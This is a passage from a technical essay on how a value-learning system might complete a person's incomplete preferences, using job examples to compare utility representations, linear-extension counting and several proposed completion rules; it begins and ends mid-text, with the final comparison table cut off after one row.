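also completes it, because raising either score raises the sum. It ranks every pair but creates ties. With w = ½, both jobs score 0.4, and so does every other job whose two scores add up to 0.8.

No continuous utility function can avoid such ties. Let u be any continuous function that respects the Pareto comparisons, and suppose u(0, 1) ≤ u(1, 0). As s rises from 0 to 1, u(s, 0) rises continuously from u(0, 0), which is less than u(0, 1), to u(1, 0), which is at least u(0, 1). So u(s, 0) equals u(0, 1) for some s, and the options (s, 0) and (0, 1) are tied. If u(0, 1) > u(1, 0), the same argument works with the criteria exchanged.

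A discontinuous utility function can avoid ties, for example by interleaving the decimal digits of the two scores, so that (0.37, 0.52) becomes 0.3572. (We write 1 as 0.999… and otherwise avoid endless nines.) Raising either score raises the result, and different jobs always get different numbers. But the trade-offs make little sense. The job (0.40, 0) gets 0.4000 and beats (0.39, 0.99), which gets 0.3999, while (0.39, 0) gets 0.3090 and loses to (0.38, 0.10), which gets 0.3180. An extra 0.01 of salary makes up for losing 0.99 of leave in the first comparison but not for losing 0.10 in the second.

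| Completion of the Pareto ranking | New ties | Utility function | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic order | no | no | no |
| Interleaved digits | no | yes | no |
| Weighted sum, 0 < w < 1 | yes | yes | yes |

### Keeping a ranking continuous

Discontinuity matters for a learner that measures outcomes imperfectly. Under the lexicographic order with salary first, (0.5 + 1/n, 0) ranks above (0.5, 1) for every n ≥ 2, but the limit (0.5, 0) ranks below it. An arbitrarily small error in the salary can therefore reverse a comparison between jobs with very different amounts of leave.

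A preorder is closed if x ≽ y whenever xₙ approaches x, yₙ approaches y, and xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n. The Pareto ranking is closed but its lexicographic completions are not, so an arbitrary completion of a closed preorder can be discontinuous.

A continuous completion has a continuous utility function if the space of outcomes is second countable. This follows from Debreu's theorem, which *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) states for every continuous total preorder on such a space. A completion is continuous if, for each outcome x, the outcomes at least as good as x form a closed set, and so do the outcomes at most as good as x. Second countability is a mild condition, which holds if we can build all the space's open sets from countably many of them, as we can for the unit square.

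Andrikopoulos raises the question of when a continuous relation has a continuous linear extension. The Pareto ranking of the square has none, because a continuous completion would have a continuous utility function and so would contain ties. If we allow ties, the following theorem covers many practical cases:

*Every closed preorder on a closed subset of a finite-dimensional Euclidean space has a completion with a continuous utility function.*

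We can derive it from a result that Özgür Evren and Efe Ok proved in 2011. For such a preorder, there is a set of continuous functions such that x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. Whenever x ≽ y fails, some function ranks y strictly higher, and by continuity it does the same for all nearby pairs. Countably many functions u₁, u₂, … are enough to cover all the failing pairs. We rescale each to take values between 0 and 1, which preserves its ranking, and add them up with weights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The sum is continuous, and whenever x ≽ y, it is at least as high for x as for y. If x ≻ y, then y ≽ x fails, so at least one term is strictly higher for x, and so is the sum. For the square, we can use salary and leave as the two functions, which gives ½s + ¼l and counts salary twice as heavily as leave.

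Requiring more continuity than this can rule out incomplete preferences. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) cites a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler about connected spaces, which are spaces in one piece. If a preorder on such a space is closed and contains at least one strict preference, and every strict preference survives all sufficiently small changes to the options, then the preorder must be complete. The Pareto ranking lacks the last property. The job (0.5, 0.5) beats (0.5, 0.4), but lowering the first job's salary by any amount makes the two incomparable. A designer who assumes both kinds of continuity therefore also assumes that the person can compare every pair of options.

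### Ranking lotteries

Most learners act under uncertainty, so they have to compare lotteries as well as outcomes. Suppose a learner ranks the three original jobs b, c, a, from best to worst. The utility function with u(a) = 0, u(c) = 0.9 and u(b) = 1 represents this ranking, and so does the one that instead has u(c) = 0.1. An even chance of a or b has expected utility 0.5 under both, so it is worse than a certain c under the first function and better under the second. A complete ranking of the jobs therefore does not determine whether the learner should choose c or the gamble.

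The learner could instead start from the person's incomplete preferences over lotteries and complete those. The completion should then satisfy independence: for all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which is better. Szpilrajn's theorem alone does not guarantee that a completion satisfies it. Suppose the person's only preferences over lotteries are those that follow from b ≻ a by independence. Then p ≽ q exactly when both lotteries give c the same probability and p gives b at least as much probability as q does. A learner can then rank c above b, and also rank an even chance of a or b above an even chance of a or c. These additions create no cycle, so some completion contains both, but together they violate independence.

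Such a learner would not follow its own plans. Suppose the person gets a if a coin lands tails, and the learner chooses between b and c if it lands heads. Before the toss, the learner plans to choose b, because it prefers an even chance of a or b to an even chance of a or c. After the coin lands heads, the learner prefers c to b, so it chooses c.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, modify Szpilrajn's argument so that every step preserves independence. They note that this always produces a complete order for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes, whatever the size of the full set of prizes. Without a continuity axiom, the result may be lexicographic. For example, a learner could rank lotteries over the three jobs by the probability of c and break ties by the probability of b. This ranking keeps b ≻ a and satisfies independence,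 but it has no utility function, for the same reason as the lexicographic order on the square.

### Representing preferences with one utility function

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, studied incomplete preferences over lotteries with finitely many prizes. He showed that if they satisfy independence and a weak continuity axiom, there is a utility function u whose expected value is higher for p than for q whenever p ≻ q, and equal whenever p ~ q. The continuity axiom is that if every mixture of p and q that contains some p is better than r, then r is not better than q. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that this axiom rules out the lexicographic order on the unit square.

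Aumann's function therefore gives a completion that satisfies independence. For the three jobs, any function with u(b) > u(a) gives such a completion, whatever value it assigns to c.

According to Seidenfeld and colleagues, Yakar Kannai showed in 1963 that the argument does not extend to infinitely many prizes, then repaired it with a stronger continuity axiom. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction* (1964), Aumann also found that Theorem B of the original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds under stronger continuity axioms, or if finitely many linear functions define the preferences.

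A single utility function also loses information. If a learner stores only u(a) = 0, u(b) = 1 and u(c) = 2, it cannot recover the fact that the person reported b ≻ a but never compared c with anything.

### Representing preferences with a set of utility functions

A set of utility functions can keep that information. In a multi-utility representation, x ≽ y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a value as y. Salary and leave form such a set for the Pareto ranking. Every preorder has a multi-utility representation, because we can turn each of Petri's tests into a function that is 1 for outcomes that pass and 0 for the rest.

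We can also recover a preorder from its completions. According to *Time functions as utilities* (2009), every preorder is the intersection of all the total preorders that extend it, so x ≽ y holds exactly when it holds in every completion.

For lotteries we want each function to be an expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that this is possible when the prizes form a compact metric space, such as a finite set or the unit square. If a preorder over all probability distributions on the prizes is closed and satisfies independence, there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

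p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p.

With finitely many prizes, the proof is geometric. By independence, whether p ≽ q depends only on the difference p − q, which describes how probability moves between the prizes. Call a move favourable if p ≽ q, or if it is a positive multiple of such a difference. The favourable moves form a convex cone, because adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another. The cone is closed because the preorder is. For any move outside a closed convex cone, some plane through the origin has the cone on one side and the move strictly on the other. A vector perpendicular to that plane, pointing to the cone's side, has one entry per prize, so it is a utility function. It gives every favourable move a value of at least zero and the excluded move a negative value. Collecting one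 such function for every excluded move gives U.

In the job example, the only favourable move is to shift probability from a to b. One possible U contains, for every real number t, the function with u(a) = 0, u(b) = 1 and u(c) = t. Any move that changes the probability of c raises expected utility for some values of t and lowers it for others. So expected utility does not fall under any function in U only when c's probability stays the same and b's does not fall.

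*Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) studies lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, using a version of continuity suited to them. If the set of all prizes is countable, every preorder that satisfies the paper's axioms has a representation as a set of expected utilities. For every uncountable set of prizes, some preorder satisfies the same axioms but has no such representation. McCarthy and colleagues found the same difference between countable and uncountable cases for more general kinds of mixtures. If a learner's prizes all have finite descriptions, there are only countably many of them, so any preorder over its lotteries that satisfies the axioms has such a representation.

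### When a utility function erases a strict preference

Although each function in U ranks every pair of lotteries, it is not always a completion. This second set represents the same preferences over the three jobs:

| Function | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u₃ | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three functions favour p over q only if p gives b at least as much probability as q does, which u₁ requires, and gives c the same probability, which u₂ and u₃ together require. But u₂ and u₃ give a and b equal utility, so a learner that maximised u₂ alone would treat the better-paid teaching post as no better than the other.

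Functions like u₂ lie at the edge of the set of acceptable utilities. If u(a) = 0, u(b) = 1 and u(c) = t for a positive t, dividing u by t gives the values 0, 1/t and 1 without changing the ranking of lotteries. As t grows, b stays above a, but the gap shrinks towards zero, and the limit is u₂. Salary alone is likewise the limit of the weighted sums ws + (1 − w)l as w approaches 1, and it gives the same value to two jobs with equal salaries but different amounts of leave.

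The theorem of Dubra and colleagues cannot exclude these functions, because the set it provides is unique only up to certain operations, including taking limits, which adds the functions on the edge. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after we add to each everything we can reach from it by rescaling with positive numbers, adding constants, averaging and taking limits.

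A function in the set gives a completion exactly when it is strictly increasing, meaning it assigns a higher expected utility to p than to q whenever p ≻ q. Averaging u₁, u₂ and u₃ with equal weights gives b the value ⅓ and both a and c the value 0, which keeps b ≻ a. More generally, McCarthy and colleagues show that if a set represents the preferences and at least one strictly increasing expected utility v exists, then some set of only strictly increasing functions also represents them. We can replace each u by the functions u + v, u + v/2, u + v/3 and so on. Each keeps every strict preference, and together they approach u closely enough to preserve its disagreements with the other functions.

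Such a v always exists for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from a countable set, if the preferences can be represented by expected utilities. With uncountably many prizes, McCarthy and colleagues construct preferences that have such a representation but no strictly increasing function at all. Dubra and colleagues proved that v exists under the conditions of their theorem, so preferences that meet those conditions have a completion that is continuous and satisfies independence.

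Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid the edge by starting from strict preferences and allowing sets of utilities that exclude their edges. In one example with three prizes, the set contains a utility function for each x strictly between 0 and 1, which assigns 0 to the worst prize, x to the middle one and 1 to the best. All these functions rank the middle prize strictly between the other two. If the set also included x = 0, its functions would no longer all rank the middle prize above the worst.

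This example also violates the usual continuity axiom for lotteries, which requires some mixture of the worst and best prizes to be worse than the middle one, and another to be better. Here every such mixture is incomparable with the middle prize. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a different axiom about limits. If lotteries Hₙ approach H, lotteries Mₙ approach M, every Mₙ is better than the corresponding Hₙ, and N is better than M, then N is better than H. A matching condition covers lotteries worse than H. Sauro (2017), in *On the hierarchical nature of partial preferences over lotteries*, shows that this difficulty is general. Sets of axioms that are equivalent for complete preferences are no longer equivalent for incomplete ones, and some of them can indirectly imply completeness when a user states certain kinds of preferences.

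### When beliefs are incomplete too

Seidenfeld and colleagues also cover people who are unsure how likely events are. Each option assigns a lottery over a countable set of prizes to each of finitely many states of the world. If strict preferences over these options are transitive and satisfy independence and the axiom about limits, a convex set of utility functions over whole options represents them. Each function keeps every strict preference between options with finitely many possible prizes, but it may turn some other strict preferences into ties.

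We want to split each function into a probability for each state and a utility for each prize that is the same in every state. To do this, Seidenfeld and colleagues add two axioms that link preferences within a state to preferences overall. These axioms guarantee only that utilities are nearly the same across states. For any finite set of prizes and any ε > 0, there is a pair of probabilities and utilities in which each prize's utility varies by at most ε across a set of states with total probability at least 1 − ε. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* strengthens the axiom about states to obtain a set made up entirely of probability and utility pairs.

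These sets of pairs need not be convex, so a compromise between two acceptable pairs may be unacceptable. Suppose a person is torn between two views about a possible recession and the value of a middling job, on a scale where the worst job is 0 and the best is 1. The numbers for the two views come from an example by Seidenfeld and colleagues. The person can choose between two options:

- **Option A** gives the middling job in a recession. Otherwise it gives a 5% chance of the best job and a 95% chance of the worst.
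- **Option B** gives an even chance of the best or worst job in a recession, and the worst job otherwise.

| View | Probability of recession | Value of middling job | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Averages of the two | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The person prefers A on both views, but a learner that averages the probabilities and the values separately prefers B. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that other compromises fail too. When two views differ in both probabilities and utilities but agree on how to rank at least two prizes, only the two original combinations of probabilities and utilities preserve every strict preference that the views share.

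Averaging the expected utilities of whole options keeps the preference, giving 0.105 for A and 0.100 for B. But with a 0.2 probability of recession, these averages require the middling job to be worth 0.325 in a recession and about 0.231 otherwise, even though each view gives it the same value in both cases. The conflict disappears if the views share probabilities or utilities, because averaging whichever one differs then also averages the expected utilities.

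## How many completions are there, and what rules pick one?

The four teaching posts and three research posts have 35 linear extensions, and larger rankings can have far too many to list. A value learner that needs a single completion therefore needs a rule for picking one. Every such rule relies on something beyond the person's preferences, such as equal spacing between outcomes or caution about gaps.

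### Counting small cases

Salary fixes the order within each group of posts, so a linear extension is determined by which three of the seven positions the research posts take. There are 7!/(4! × 3!) = 35 ways to choose these positions. In general, two separate chains of m and k outcomes have (m + k)!/(m! × k!) linear extensions, which is 184,756 for two chains of ten. If the person ranks nothing, all n! orders of n outcomes are linear extensions.

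Allowing ties raises the number of completions from 35 to 129. To see this, build a completion from the top down. The next level contains a teaching post, a research post, or one of each in a tie. If C(m, k) is the number of completions for chains of m and k outcomes, then

C(m, k) = C(m − 1, k) + C(m, k − 1) + C(m − 1, k − 1),

with C(m, 0) = C(0, k) = 1. This gives C(2, 1) = 5, the five completions of the three-job ranking, and C(4, 3) = 129.

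The best-paid teaching post, t₄, comes first in 20 of the 35 linear extensions, and the best-paid research post, r₃, comes first in the other 15. t₄ comes first more often only because there are more teaching posts, so this is not evidence that the person leans towards teaching.

### Why counting is hard in general

A computer can count the linear extensions of any finite partial order by considering each outcome that could come first, counting the ways to order the rest, and adding up the results. It saves time by storing the count for each set of remaining outcomes. The seven posts have 5 × 4 = 20 such sets, but n outcomes with no comparisons between them have 2ⁿ.

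Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions, where a computer can check each proposed solution quickly. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for counting linear extensions would also give a fast way to count, for example, the assignments of true and false that satisfy a logical formula.

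Dittmer and Pak (2020), in *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets*, proved that counting linear extensions remains #P-complete even when no three outcomes form a chain. They convert a partial order on n outcomes into several two-level partial orders, one for each prime p between n and n². The number of linear extensions of each two-level order determines the remainder when the original count is divided by p. Together, the remainders determine the original count, so a fast way to count the linear extensions of two-level orders would yield a fast way to count them for every partial order.

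*Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) reduced the time for an exact count with n outcomes to about 1.791ⁿ steps, using ideas developed with the help of AI models. The algorithm saves time by treating some incomparable outcomes as interchangeable once they face the same remaining constraints. For 50 outcomes, 1.791ⁿ is about 4.5 trillion, compared with 1.1 quadrillion for 2ⁿ.

### Sampling completions

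A learner can also sample linear extensions at random. It starts with any linear extension and repeatedly picks two neighbouring outcomes. If the person does not prefer one to the other, it swaps them with probability one half. Harris (2011) explains in *Counting Linear Extensions of a Partial Order* why all linear extensions eventually become almost equally likely. Alexander Karzanov and Leonid Khachiyan showed that on the order of n⁶ log n steps are enough. *Mixing times of lozenge tiling and card shuffling Markov chains* lowers this to the order of n³ log n and gives a partial order that needs that many steps.

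About 400 independent samples are enough to estimate the share of linear extensions that put one outcome above another, to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating the total number takes more work. Harris describes a method that adds comparisons one at a time and estimates the share of the remaining linear extensions that are consistent with each new comparison. In the three-job ranking, two thirds of the linear extensions put c above a, and half of those also put c above b. That leaves one linear extension, so the original number was 1 ÷ (2/3 × 1/2) = 3.

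According to *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017), one such method needs about 2n²ε⁻² ln(4/δ) samples to estimate the count within a relative error of ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50 outcomes, a relative error of 10% and 95% confidence, this is about 2.2 million samples.

Beichl and Jensen (2019), in *A Sequential Importance Sampling Algorithm for Estimating Linear Extensions*, argue that the methods with polynomial guarantees had not produced a practical technique. They improve on an older method by Donald Knuth, which builds a linear extension by random choices and multiplies the numbers of options at each step. If we rank the three jobs from the bottom, we first choose between a and c. If we pick a, we then choose between b and c, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4. If we pick c, the rest is forced and the product is 2. The average is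 3, the correct count. In larger rankings the products can vary widely, so Beichl and Jensen make some options more likely than others and adjust the estimate to compensate.

### Using the count to choose questions

If the person has preferences the learner has not yet observed, the learner can ask about a pair that divides the remaining linear extensions as evenly as possible. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities, so they cannot always settle which of the 35 orders of the seven posts is correct. Six answers are always enough if the learner repeatedly asks which of the two best remaining posts is better and ranks that one next.

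Some partial orders have no pair that divides their linear extensions evenly. In the three-job ranking, the best split is one third to two thirds. The 1/3–2/3 conjecture states that every finite partial order with an unranked pair has a pair that splits its linear extensions at least this evenly. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (Aires, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proves that every such order has a pair that does slightly better than 27.6% to 72.4%, the first general improvement in over 30 years. The previous bound was exact for a certain infinite partial order, so any improvement had to use finiteness. The paper also proves the full conjecture for partial orders with a large enough set of mutually incomparable outcomes.

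With such a pair, either answer rules out at least 27.6% of the remaining linear extensions, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of extensions. If the person can't answer because the preference itself is missing, the learner needs another way to choose.

### The nearest total order

One option is to change the recorded preferences as little as possible. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, represents preferences as a directed graph with an arrow from x to y when the person prefers x to y. The method looks for the total orders without ties that can be reached by adding and removing the fewest arrows. It also works when the preferences contain cycles, but finding even one such order is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

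niplav proves that this is the same as removing the smallest possible set of arrows that breaks every cycle, then listing all the linear extensions of what remains, for every such set. Mr Jones's cycle of three properties has three nearest orders, one for each arrow that the method could remove. If the data have no cycles, every linear extension is equally near. The method therefore returns all 35 orders of the seven posts.

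This table gives niplav's results for directed graphs of up to seven nodes. The figures for one to five nodes cover every graph, and those for six and seven come from random samples.

| Nodes | Mean number of nearest total orders | Graphs with only one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.625 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 9.43 | 9.9% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6.2% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 3.6% |

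An earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, gave higher mean numbers of nearest orders, reaching about 40 at six nodes. A hand count for two nodes supports the later figures. Two nodes can have no arrow, one arrow in either direction, or both arrows. These four graphs have 2, 1, 1 and 2 nearest orders, so the average is 1.5 rather than the draft's 1.875.

The mean roughly doubles with each extra node but falls as a share of all possible orders. At seven nodes it is 36.4, or 0.7% of 5,040. We can infer little about real people from these averages, because random graphs contain many cycles and real preferences are not random arrows. But they show that minimising changes rarely produces a single answer, even when the data contain many comparisons.

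### Average position

A learner could instead combine all the linear extensions. For example, it could put x above y if most of them do, but these majority preferences can form cycles. *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements* (2026) reports a census of such cycles for partial orders on 14 outcomes.

Ranking outcomes by their average position avoids cycles because each outcome gets a number. Harris notes that social scientists use this method to rank consumer products and athletes. Counting from the bottom, the average positions of the seven posts are:

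- Teaching: 1.6, 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4
- Research: 2, 4 and 6

So t₄ ranks above r₃. Like the count of first places, this ranking depends on the number of posts in each group. If the learner adds two slightly worse-paid versions of r₁, the average position of r₃ becomes 8.33 out of 9 and t₄'s becomes 8. r₃ now ranks above t₄, although neither post has changed.

### Equal steps along each chain

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, proposed a rule that turns a preorder directly into a utility function. If the preorder consists of separate chains, the rule puts neighbouring outcomes in a chain two units apart and centres each chain on zero. An outcome that the person compares with nothing else gets zero. For the seven posts, the utilities from worst to best are:

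- Teaching: −3, −1, 1 and 3
- Research: −2, 0 and 2

The resulting order is t₄, r₃, t₃, r₂, t₂, r₁, t₁.

For other preorders, the rule first merges tied outcomes. It then links two outcomes if one is better and no other outcome lies between them. Outcomes belong to the same group if a path of links, followed in either direction, connects them. Within each group, the rule minimizes the sum of squared utility differences across links. It requires the unsquared differences to add up to twice the number of links, the average utility to be zero, and better outcomes to have at least as much utility as worse ones.

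The five jobs with b ≻ a, a ≻ e, d ≻ c and d ≻ a form one group with four links, and the utilities across every link can differ by two. The utilities are then 1.6 for b and d, −0.4 for a and c, and −2.4 for e. The differences cannot always be equal. If one route from the worst outcome to the best has two links and another has three, both routes must have the same total difference in utility. The rule then makes the difference across each link 2.5 on the first route and about 1.67 on the second.

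David Holmes pointed out that the rule is sensitive to how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose we add two near-copies of r₁: r₁′, which pays one cent less, and r₁″, which pays two cents less. The utilities then become:

| Post | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| t₄ | 3 | 3 |
| r₃ | 2 | 4 |
| r₂ | 0 | 2 |
| r₁ | −2 | 0 |
| r₁′ | – | −2 |
| r₁″ | – | −4 |

The utilities of the other teaching posts don't change. Adding two almost identical jobs at the bottom of the research chain moves r₃ from below t₄ to above it.

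Armstrong replied that each preorder should represent one simple mental model, in which all preferences have the same weight. Very weak preferences, such as those between the near-copies, belong in a separate preorder with a low weight. The learner then adds the utilities from the two preorders, so r₃ stays below t₄. But the main preorder must treat the near-copies as tied with r₁. If it omits them, it gives them zero utility, which puts them above r₁ and reverses the preference for higher pay. Armstrong's answer therefore works only if the learner has information about which preferences are weak.

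Holmes suggested using that information directly, by dividing each squared difference by the strength of the preference. This makes the steps in a chain proportional to strength. This change alone makes the problem worse, because the research chain still has four links and so a total length of eight. If the near-copies take up almost none of this length, the three lowest posts get about −2.4, r₂ gets 1.6 and r₃ gets 5.6. To fix this, the rule would also have to stop basing a chain's length and centre on the number of outcomes in it.

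### Later versions of Armstrong's rule

Armstrong replaced the preorder in *Toy model piece #4* because it allowed too many kinds of structure. The new version uses a one-to-one map that takes an outcome to a worse one, for example the same world with one fewer person. Repeating the map produces chains or cycles. Outcomes in the same cycle are equally good. Steps within a chain are equal, and Armstrong rescales them so that every full chain has the same total length. The map cannot express a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, because it would have to map apples to two outcomes. Armstrong would split this into two preferences.

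This version defines differences in utility only within a chain, so it does not compare teaching with research. Armstrong's next version does. It looks for the utility function that comes closest to the differences in all the person's preferences, giving more weight to stronger ones. It then gives every unconnected group the same average utility. For the seven posts, this gives:

- Teaching: −1/2, −1/6, 1/6 and 1/2
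- Research: −1/2, 0 and 1/2

Now t₄ and r₃ tie, and they still tie after the near-copies are added. But the five research posts then get −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2, so the utility of r₁ rises from −1/2 to 0, which moves r₁ from below t₂ to above it. Near-copies can therefore still reverse a comparison, though not the one at the top.

### When outcomes have no neighbours

Armstrong's 2019 rule also depends on each outcome having immediate neighbours. If a salary can be any real number, there is always another salary between any two, so no two posts form a link. Each post is then its own group with an average utility of zero, so the rule gives every post zero and erases the preference for higher pay. The same happens if salaries can only be fractions, even though the fractions can be listed.

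Rounding restores the links, but the result depends on the rounding unit. Suppose teaching salaries range from €30,000 to €40,000. Rounding to the nearest €1,000 leaves 11 posts, and the best-paid one gets a utility of 10, whereas rounding to the nearest €100 leaves 101 posts and raises that utility to 100. A designer who used a smaller unit for teaching than for research would therefore favour the best-paid teaching posts.

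### Strengths of preference

In Holmes's own proposal, the person also reports how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, for some pairs of outcomes. These strengths fit a utility function exactly when they add up to zero around every loop, counting a step from better to worse as negative. For example, if b is better than a by 1 and d is better than b by 1, then d must be better than a by 2.

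If the strengths pass this test, we can give one outcome in each connected group the value zero and calculate the others from the reported strengths. This determines every difference within a group but leaves the differences between groups open. With k groups, we can keep one fixed and shift all the values in each of the others by any constant, so we have to choose k − 1 constants, or offsets. Once we have chosen them, the utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit.

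The seven posts form two groups, so there is one offset, x. Suppose every step within a group has strength 1. The teaching posts then have values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the research posts have values x, x + 1 and x + 2. As x increases, the research posts move up past the teaching posts together. Each of the six whole-number values of x from −2 to 3 gives a different order with ties, and the remaining values of x give seven orders without ties. Knowing the strengths reduces the 129 completions to these 13.

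One more answer can settle all 12 comparisons between teaching and research. If the person says that r₁ is as good as t₂, then x = 1, and the other comparisons follow. Adding a near-copy of an option, such as an r₁′ that is worse than r₁ by 0.001, doesn't change the differences between the existing options.

Real reports of strength will often fail the loop test. Suppose b is better than a by 1, c is better than b by 1, but c is better than a by 3. HodgeRank, which niplav discusses, finds the utilities whose differences have the smallest sum of squared errors from the reports. Here it gives a, b and c the values −4/3, 0 and 4/3, so each difference is off by 1/3. The method is fast and can handle cycles, but the data still do not determine the offset between unconnected groups.

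### The closest match in choices

*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2024) compares rankings by the choices they allow. A ranking allows a person to choose any option that no other option on the menu beats. To compare two rankings, we count the options on each menu that only one of them allows, then add up the counts over all menus. The best complete approximation of an incomplete ranking is the complete ranking with the smallest total when compared with it.

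For the three-job ranking, both b and c are acceptable when all three jobs are available, and both jobs are acceptable in each of the menus {a, c} and {b, c}. The table gives the number of differences for each completion. The menu {a, b} adds none, because every completion ranks b above a.

| Completion | {a, c} | {b, c} | {a, b, c} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and c tie above a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
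| b above a tie between a and c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any of the three without ties | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the best approximation, c ties with b. By contrast, Nishimura and Ok show that if we measure distance by counting disagreements over pairs, all completions that strictly rank every previously incomparable pair are equally close to the original ranking, so we can't use this distance to choose between them.

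They also prove that a best approximation is always a completion, although the definition does not require this, and that adding any more ties to it would lose one of the original strict preferences. This leads to a simpler calculation. Each outcome x gets a score of 2 to the power of the number of outcomes that the completion ranks no higher than x, including x itself. The best approximation is the completion with the highest total score. The scores for the rows above are 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, 8 + 4 + 4 = 16 and 8 + 4 + 2 = 14.

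For separate chains, the best approximation ties the best outcomes, then the second-best, and so on. For the seven posts, it gives {t₄, r₃}, {t₃, r₂}, {t₂, r₁} and {t₁}. Removing all the top outcomes at each step gives the same result, so Nishimura and Ok provide a reason for starting at the top rather than the bottom. Adding near-copies of r₁ below r₁ doesn't change the top levels. But adding two slightly better copies of r₃ pushes r₃ down to the third level, below t₃ and t₄.

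The number of inferior options can matter even more. Suppose the person prefers teaching post a to k other teaching posts, does not rank those k posts against one another, and cannot compare research post c with any of them. The best approximation ties c with a if k = 1, and with the worse posts if k is 3 or more. If k = 2, the two are equally good. Tying c with a means always choosing c over the worse posts when a is unavailable, and the number of menus where this matters grows with k. So adding worse teaching posts can move c from the top of the ranking to the bottom, although the person has learned nothing about c.

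The method also gives two criteria equal weight if they have the same number of grades. If jobs have whole-number scores from 1 to m for salary and leave, and the person prefers higher scores on both, the best approximation ranks jobs by the sum of the two scores. The trade-off between salary and leave therefore depends on how the designer defines the grades.

Nishimura and Ok's results cover only finite sets, and their rule counts every menu equally. A learner with information about which options its user will face could weight the menus accordingly, but that would be a different rule and might pick a different completion.

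### Cautious completion

A cautious rule is to judge each option by the least favourable view of it. In 2010 Itzhak Gilboa, Fabio Maccheroni and colleagues studied this rule for a person who has one utility function but is unsure about probabilities. The person firmly prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability they consider reasonable, and higher under at least one. If they firmly prefer neither, they compare the lowest expected utility of each option.

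Suppose the probability of a recession is between 0.1 and 0.3, and the person's utility is measured in euros. A bonus pays €100 if there is no recession and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is between €70 and €90, so the person cannot rank it against a certain €80. Under the cautious rule, the bonus is worth €70, so the person chooses the certain €80.

Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva (2015) applied the same approach to people who are unsure about their tastes. A set of utility functions represents the person's firm preferences, as in a multi-utility representation. For each function, there is a certain amount of money that is as good as the lottery, and the rule values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. For example, an even chance of €100 or nothing is worth €50 with u(x) = x, but only €25 with u(x) = √x, because half of √100 is 5 and 5² is 25.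 If the set contains both functions, the person's firm preferences don't rank the lottery against a certain €30. The cautious rule values the lottery at €25, so the person chooses the €30.

Converting each lottery into money is important because utilities from different functions have no common scale. Suppose one function gives a, b and c the values 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 0, 1 and −1. The lower value is 0 for a, 1 for b and −1 for c, so c ranks last. Adding 3 to every value in the second function leaves its preferences unchanged, but the lower values become 0, 1 and 2, and c ranks first.

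The choice of yardstick can also decide the result. Suppose a teaching post pays €35,000 and a research post pays €40,000. The research post is as good as a teaching post paying €30,000 on one view and €50,000 on another. If we measure in teaching salaries, the cautious value of the research post is €30,000, so the teaching post wins. If we measure in research salaries, the cautious value of the teaching post is less than €40,000, because it is worse than the research post on the second view, so the research post wins. Cautious completion is therefore easiest to justify when one option is a natural safe benchmark, such as money or keeping things as they are.

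Ranking options by their worst-case values can also erase a strict preference. The recession bonus is worth at least €70 under every reasonable probability and more than €70 under all but one, so the person prefers it to a certain €70. The cautious rule ranks the two equally, so although it keeps every weak preference, in this case it is not a completion in the sense used so far. Adding a small multiple of the average of the highest and lowest expected values would restore the strict preference but make the rule slightly less cautious.

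The rule also violates independence. It treats the bonus and a certain €70 as equally good, but they no longer tie when each is mixed equally with a second bonus that pays €100 only in a recession. Mixing the two bonuses gives an even chance of €100 or nothing whether or not there is a recession, which is worth €50. Mixing the certain €70 with the second bonus is worth only €40 in the worst case.

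### What each rule adds

The table compares the rules on the two best posts, before and after adding two near-copies of r₁ below it.

| Rule | Before | After | Main addition to the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest total order (niplav) | undecided | undecided | no ties; every arrow counts equally |
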